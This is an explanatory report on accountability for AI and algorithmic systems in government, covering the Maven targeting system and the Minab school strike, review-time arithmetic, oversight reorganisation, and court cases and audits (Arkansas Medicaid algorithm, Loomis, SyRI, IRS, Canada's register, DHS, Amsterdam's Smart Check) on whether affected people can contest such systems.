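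The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that more review was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

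Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that lawmakers called for publication in July. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, and Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to hold them until after the November elections. Without the findings, outsiders cannot establish who reviewed the site, what they saw on their screens, or how long they had.

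### Whether Maven caused the error

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Militaries make such mistakes without Maven. The DIA would still have kept an outdated record if Maven had never existed, and nobody has shown that a target list drawn up by hand would have left that record out.

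Defense One argues that Maven let the process run faster than people could validate its steps. Speed in 2026 might explain why nobody corrected the record before the strike, but it cannot explain why the record had been wrong for about ten years. Investigators could test whether speed mattered by comparing the error rate among targets that got a long review with the rate among similar targets that got a short one. They could also check whether reviewers rejected fewer of the sites that Maven recommended than of those that people proposed.

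Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that looking for an isolated AI mistake is too narrow, and that AI targeting systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. The available evidence fits this explanation better than the two simpler ones, since an old record does more damage when software can turn it into a recommendation within minutes. But none of the three can be confirmed without the unpublished findings.

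### What a commander's approval can examine

Commanders kept formal authority throughout. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March that responsibility would in the end fall on a commander, and not on the software or the people who wrote it. How much effective authority commanders have depends on what they can take into account when giving approval.

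Whoever sets the ranking criteria has some authority over how staff time is allocated, because a busy staff may have time to examine closely only the sites near the top. The commander could ask for a different order, but would need a reason to think that a site near the bottom mattered more or that one near the top was a mistake.

When several reviewers rely on the same data, they may catch few more errors than one reviewer would. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each miss 20% of wrongly chosen targets. If they work from separate information and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss 8 in 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same record, whatever misleads the first will probably mislead the others, and close to 200 in 1,000 could pass all three reviews. Before Maven, staff had to consult eight or nine systems, which was slow and caused errors, but also gave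 them more chances to notice when two sources disagreed.

More advice from lawyers would have helped only if it had led somebody to question the record, because the legal rule was clear. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if somebody had identified it as a school.

### Time for judgement or routine approval

Maven's supporters argue that faster processing frees people to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it presents no measurements of either.

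Critics fear that human review will weaken. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

Which of them is right depends largely on how many targets the staff must process. The checking time for each target is

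c = S/n − p

where S is the total staff time available, n is the number of targets, and p is the time needed to prepare each one. Take an imaginary staff with 200 working hours a day, and software that cuts preparation from four hours to 15 minutes.

| | Targets a day | Preparation per target | Checking per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 40 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| With it, same number of targets | 40 | 15 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
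| With it, four times as many | 160 | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| With it, ten times as many | 400 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The software gives this staff more time to review each target, as supporters claim, until the workload quadruples. Beyond that point reviewers have less time than before, as critics warn. If the commander keeps the number of targets at 40, reviewers have nearly five times as long for each one. At 400 targets they have a quarter of the original time, even though the software works as promised. Cutting the staff has the same effect as adding targets, so the staff time saved in the 20-to-2,000 comparison cannot also be used for longer reviews.

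The military has been fairly open about how it wants to use the time saved. Cooper praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and Klare reports that officials value the speed because it lets them strike Iranian forces before those forces can rebuild. This suggests that much of that time went into more targets. Bloomberg's sources described misplaced confidence in Maven, which also supports the critics. The soldiers who switched off failing algorithms are evidence for the other side, but their unit had helped develop the software, and many newer users have no such experience.

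Senior commanders and the politicians above them, rather than Palantir's engineers, choose n in the formula. Managers therefore have the power to set the pace, just as managers had the power to change ICE's detention tool.

### Using AI to check the target list

AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that software would probably have detected the changes in the satellite images, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application that can search documents for signs of civilians near a target, which staff rarely have time to do by hand. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World.

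Such a check is valuable if it brings in information from outside the target record. Comparing the Minab record with a public map might have revealed a conflict, but asking a second model to review the same record would not have. A map check can also create false confidence, because many small schools and clinics are not on any map. Checks offer much more protection if a conflict takes the site off the target list by default until a person resolves it.

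### Which office oversees Maven

Project Maven began under the Pentagon's intelligence under-secretary, but the Biden administration divided it in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, took over the imagery work, including the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions.

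On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo ordering another change. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the terms.

| Responsibility | Before the memo | Under the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Running and overseeing the Smart System | Mainly the NGA, with the digital office | The digital office |
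| Authorising it to operate | The NGA | The under-secretary for research and engineering |
| Contracts with Palantir | Existing Maven contracts | A single Army agreement |

The transfer of oversight was due within 30 days, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The memo also required the department to make Maven a "program of record", with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. The reported terms do not mention Minab. The stated reasons were stable funding, rigorous testing and clearer accountability.

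One under-secretary now has more of the control over the Smart System. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* reports that the research and engineering office had already taken charge of the digital office. The same part of the Pentagon therefore both runs the system and authorises its operation. This makes it easier to identify who is accountable, but it also means that an intelligence agency whose staff know how images can mislead no longer takes part in deciding whether the system is fit to use.

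Control of the models and data is less settled. The NGA has its own Maven programme, which produces computer-vision models. Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing about that programme would change (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). If so, one office will run the screen that commanders use, while another builds the models that label the images on it. The DIA still keeps the target databases. Under the memo's reported terms, nobody is responsible for making sure that a correction in one of these places reaches the others, and a failure to pass on a correction seems to be what happened at Minab.

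Becoming a permanent programme could help Maven get formal training. Probasco told DefenseScoop that it had lacked this because the armed services do not take on such tasks until a system has permanent status. By then every major American command had licences for it. She also worried that the new structure might stifle the quick changes that had made Maven popular, such as those soldiers and developers made together when an algorithm performed poorly because of the weather.

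In his memo, Feinberg asks for a plan that might move Maven again, into an office responsible for connecting the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the move could turn Maven from a system that proposes targets for people to review into one they use to command operations directly. The official said it could also tie the department to Palantir for a decade.

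## How courts, auditors and affected people check these systems

The parents of the children killed in Minab have no practical way to find out what Central Command's reviewers saw on their screens. People who object to a civilian agency's decision can often appeal, sue or ask for records, but to benefit from these rights they must learn that the agency used a system, obtain its inputs and logic, show that it made an error, and reach a body able to order a change. Contestability is the practical ability to do all four. NHeLP, an American health law advocacy group, applies a similar test to Medicaid software.

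Suppose a database credits the warehouse worker with the wages of someone with the same name, which raises her risk score. She has no reason to question the score if nobody tells her about it, and she can't find the wages without seeing the data behind it. Once she has the data, she can prove the mistake with a letter from her employer. A tribunal can then correct her claim, but it may have no power to make the agency look for the same mistake in other people's claims.

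In the UK, asylum claimants usually cannot check the AI summaries of their interviews, because the Home Office does not tell them that AI was used. Elsewhere, people have had more success in checking such systems, though often only by suing.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. In Arkansas, a nurse used to decide how many hours of care each person got. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), and almost half of the people on the programme lost some care, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit.

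*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. A nurse still visited and asked questions, but an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place her in a category, which determined her hours. For some people, a three instead of a four on a single answer meant dozens fewer hours a month.

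The nurses could not explain the cuts. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalls that they told his clients, "It's not me; it's the computer." He learned how the algorithm worked only after he filed a federal lawsuit in 2016.

The error came to light in court when De Liban had Brant Fries, who leads the research network that designed the algorithm, work out one plaintiff's category by hand from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The vendor accepted that the miscoding was its mistake. Fries disputed that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York used the same version, but he calculated that it had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries.

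Ordinary appeals had not uncovered either problem. At one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. If the 196 were typical, about 37 of them had lost out because of the software version that ignored diabetes. A hearing officer could compare the nurse's answers with the person's condition and find nothing wrong, because the fault was in the software. The Markup (2020) likewise concludes that people had little chance to challenge the algorithm without the lawsuit.

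Idaho had a similar problem with a formula that it built itself and then withheld as a trade secret. According to Richard Eppink, a lawyer who sued the state, the officials who heard appeals would say that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise."

### What the Arkansas courts changed

In November 2016 the federal court ordered Arkansas to explain each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to the person's health, but did not forbid the algorithm. The state improved its notices, so people could better see how the system reached its decisions, but the ruling did not get them more care. The state started using RUGs again and cut Dobbs's hours a second time after briefly restoring them.

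Seven beneficiaries went to state court to challenge how the agency had adopted the rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that they did not have to use the agency's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the agency's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the agency from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it adopted the rule properly, according to the agency's account of the case.

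The agency proposed an emergency rule that same week to keep the algorithm. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Griffen suspended the rule and held the agency in contempt. The state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order, although the chief justice wrote in dissent that the agency "appears to have circumvented" the ban, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

A state judge had banned the algorithm, but Arkansas could not go back to having nurses allocate hours. The federal government helps pay for the programme, and its Medicaid agency told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" because the agency would not approve a subjective method, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

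In January 2019 Arkansas introduced a different tool, in which a contractor's nurse asks the questions and another algorithm sorts people into tiers. Three people sued after the agency cut or ended their care while their appeals were pending. The agency said it had done so by mistake. In December 2022 the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss their claims, including those against individual officials. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, the state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its appeals and notices and to keep key statistics.

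The plaintiffs in these cases won on notices, rulemaking and appeals. No court barred the use of an algorithm to set care hours, so the agencies could correct the procedure and keep using one. The lawsuits still achieved more than individual appeals could. Tech Policy Press points out that when one person wins a Medicaid appeal, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too.

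### Teacher scores, a prison sentence and welfare data

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and it considered these scores when deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers knew about the system because the district gave them their scores. But SAS kept its code secret, the district did not check the scores, and teachers could not recalculate their own. Correcting one teacher's score could also have required SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed everyone else's.

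In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let teachers go to trial on their claim that they could not meaningfully contest a dismissal. He rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Loomis could check the answers and records behind the scores, but the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighted that information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

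The Dutch SyRI system combined data from several public bodies to pick out people for fraud checks. The government did not notify the people whose data it analysed and would not disclose the risk model. Civil society groups challenged the law behind the system, so they did not need to find someone it had wrongly flagged. The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law violated the right to private life.

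| Case | What the challengers attacked | What the court required | What the authorities then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, federal court | Unexplained cuts in care | Specific reasons in each notice | Improved the notices and resumed using RUGs |
| Arkansas, state court | A rule adopted without proper public notice | No RUGs until the agency adopted the rule properly | Tried an emergency rule, then changed tools |
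| Houston | Dismissals based on scores teachers could not check | A trial on the fairness of the procedure | Settled, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over unverifiable scores |
| *Loomis* | A sentence informed by a secret formula | Written warnings and limits on how judges use the score | Kept using the tool |
| SyRI | The law that authorised the system | An end to reliance on that law | Did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI |

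### Why courts disagreed about secrecy

Secrecy helped the government in *Loomis* but hurt the Dutch government in The Hague, largely because the burden of proof fell on different parties. Loomis had to show that the score had made his sentencing unfair, which was difficult without the formula. In The Hague, the government had to justify an intrusion into private life. Because it withheld the model, the court could not verify that the safeguards were adequate or that the system did not discriminate, and counted that uncertainty against the government.

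The courts also differed on how much the score mattered. In Houston it could be the main reason for ending a career. The Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one factor among several, partly because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. His assurance is weak evidence that the score had no effect, much like the Home Office caseworkers' belief that AI summaries had not influenced them. In the Utah trial, judges kept most of their authority, but seeing a score changed some of their bail decisions.

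The Wisconsin court may have had its own doubts. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limitations. A warning might make a judge more cautious, but it does not help a defendant show that his score is wrong.

The Houston judge did not think the teachers were entitled to SAS's trade secrets. He wrote that if a secret algorithm made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy of using it for such decisions. A company can then keep its code, but the agency may have to find another basis for dismissing people.

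Disclosing an algorithm does not ensure that people will find errors in how it is used, as Arkansas shows. The state's algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages and its designer explained it in open court, yet the agency had not noticed that its vendor was running the wrong calculation. A beneficiary who received those pages would have needed an expert to find the mistake.

### What auditors found in 2026

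An auditor can demand internal documents without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manages the risks of its AI. IRS managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they had checked whether the data behind their high-impact models was good enough, but only one of the five cases examined had documents describing the tests (Bracken 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

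Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Missing paperwork does not show that a model is inaccurate, and the checks may have been thorough. But if a taxpayer challenged one of those four models, the agency would have to rely on the memories of employees, some of whom may have left. IRS officials acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but the inspectors found that the officials had not made it a priority. IRS management agreed to standardise and document the data checks, and said it had already done so.

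The IRS had also not finished assessing the risks of some models already in use. It promised to complete those assessments by November 2026, seven months after the government-wide deadline. The agency's written policy already calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

An earlier audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. The agency had withheld 65 of them from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects, which left at most 61 that the public could learn about. GAO also found that the inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said the agency had under contract to help build criminal cases. Defendants could not have found these tools in the inventory, and auditors who relied on it to choose what to examine would have missed them.

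The Agriculture Department missed the April 2026 deadline for basic risk controls, and its inspector general concluded that it had prioritised adopting AI over cybersecurity and governance, MeriTalk reported. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommended assessing each system's risks before allowing it onto the department's network. The Veterans Affairs inspector general found that leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation had led to insufficient risk management for AI chat tools, according to FedScoop.

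Inspectors general can publish findings and make recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to switch off a model or reopen a taxpayer's case. Their reports are most useful to those who can, such as ministers, legislatures or courts.

### What Canada's AI register leaves out

A public register could help people learn that a system exists. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, development status, data sources, developer, expected results and any official collections of personal information it uses.

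Government employees are the main users of 86% of the systems, and about 21% of the systems use personal information. Outside vendors developed 38%, including 46 systems by Microsoft. Only 39% were in production, while 44% were still in development, so the total is a poor guide to how many systems affect anyone today.

The entries contain much less about how officials use a system's output. Few describe staff training, and many entries for systems that classify or summarise do not mention that the system can make mistakes. About a quarter do not specify the system's data. Canada's border agency has a tool called Fuzzy Search that flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry includes little about how officers review a flag. A traveller could learn from the entry that the tool exists, but not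 whether it had flagged her or whether an officer was free to ignore the flag.

Canada requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments in the register. They also cite a separate count that found published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may not need an assessment, so the compliance rate may be higher than 4%.

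The register also has no entry named Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications in bulk. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it could appear under another name. The immigration department has maintained that Chinook does not use AI, which would also explain its absence. A register limited to AI could omit Robodebt's income averaging for the same reason, although whether the software counts as AI matters little to a person who gets a wrong decision.

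*Bureaucratic Silences* examines the register's wording, not how the systems work in practice. An agency may train its officers well without mentioning it in the register. Das and colleagues also used a framework that emphasises discretion and uncertainty to interpret the entries, which made them likely to notice when those subjects were missing. Even so, they reasonably conclude that the register makes systems visible without making them contestable, because an entry describes a system in general and not any particular decision.

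### Homeland Security and the "principal basis" test

The federal safeguards for high-impact AI apply only if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using this definition to avoid the safeguards. Froude is a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group that often opposes the administration. She says federal policy presumes several tools in the department's inventory to be high-impact, but the department decided they were not, on the grounds that its staff do not fully rely on the output when making decisions.

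One example is a surveillance tower at the border that detects people, vehicles and animals and alerts agents when it identifies a likely person. The department says the AI "merely alerts" agents to the kinds of objects it has learned to detect. Froude responds that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

The department is partly right, because an alert does not establish who somebody is or whether an agent may arrest them. An agent can also look at the image before driving out. But agents review only the places where the tower raised an alert, so the tower still has a share in allocation authority even with this review.

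The department's reasoning also seems to apply a stricter test than the policy does. Something can be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the only one, so a system's output can qualify even if staff do not "fully" rely on it. If a border agent goes to a location because of an alert and then uses his own judgement about whom to question, the alert is still a principal basis for the decision to go there.

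Froude's broader argument, that people cannot review an AI output independently once they have seen it, is less convincing. The Douglas County caseworkers mostly kept to their own view after seeing risk scores, although they had discussed each case before opening its score. Whether an output influences staff depends on how they work. DHS could test the tower's influence by checking how often agents patrol places where it has raised no alert.

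An agency that decides a tool falls outside the definition avoids all the safeguards, including the duty to offer an appeal, and the person affected has no obvious way to challenge that decision.

### Amsterdam's decision to stop

Amsterdam did much of this checking itself. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate, hoping to make the process fairer and more effective. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in 2025.

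The city first had to decide what fairness meant. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 from group A and 200 from group B contain a serious error. In both groups, a model flags 60% of the applications with errors and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applications with an error | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged applications that were correct | 90 | 80 |
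| Share of correct applications flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 60% | 40% |

The model flags honest applicants at the same rate in both groups, but a flag is much more likely to be wrong in group A. When errors are more common in one group's applications than in the other's, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both the share of honest applicants it flags and the share of its flags that are wrong. Amsterdam focused on how the burden of wrongful investigations was divided between groups.

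Smart Check did not use nationality or gender as inputs, but an early version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in training. In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. It was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

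A pilot of that size produces few wrongful flags in each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. But the city had set out to build a model that was fairer and more accurate than its staff, and it had no evidence that the model was either. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected city official responsible for welfare, ended the project. The Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of welfare recipients, had opposed the model from early on, but the project continued until the pilot results came in.

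Amsterdam collected the evidence itself and somebody with authority acted on it, so no applicant had to discover an error or hire a lawyer. This process worked partly because the city had decided in advance what would count as a failure and had not yet replaced its old process. Arkansas moved thousands of people onto RUGs before anyone had noticed the faults. With Smart Check stopped, Amsterdam's caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and their choices may be biased too.

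### Legal duties in late 2026

In the European Union, data protection law currently protects people more than the AI Act does. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Some decision-support systems could therefore fall under the stricter rules for automated decisions even though an official signs the decision. In February 2025 the court added that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose, an intermediate option that Loomis did not have.

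Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, among other practices. Its main duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and asylum, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public bodies will then have to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights, tell people when one has helped to make a decision about them, and in many cases explain its role on request. Register entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control will not be public. The deadline for many systems that public authorities already use is August 2030.

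In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to assess high-impact AI systems, train the people who use them, offer those affected a way to appeal and give the public a way to comment. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. The memo is not a statute, so a later administration can replace it, just as it replaced one issued under President Biden. It does not bind the states, which run programmes such as home care in Arkansas.
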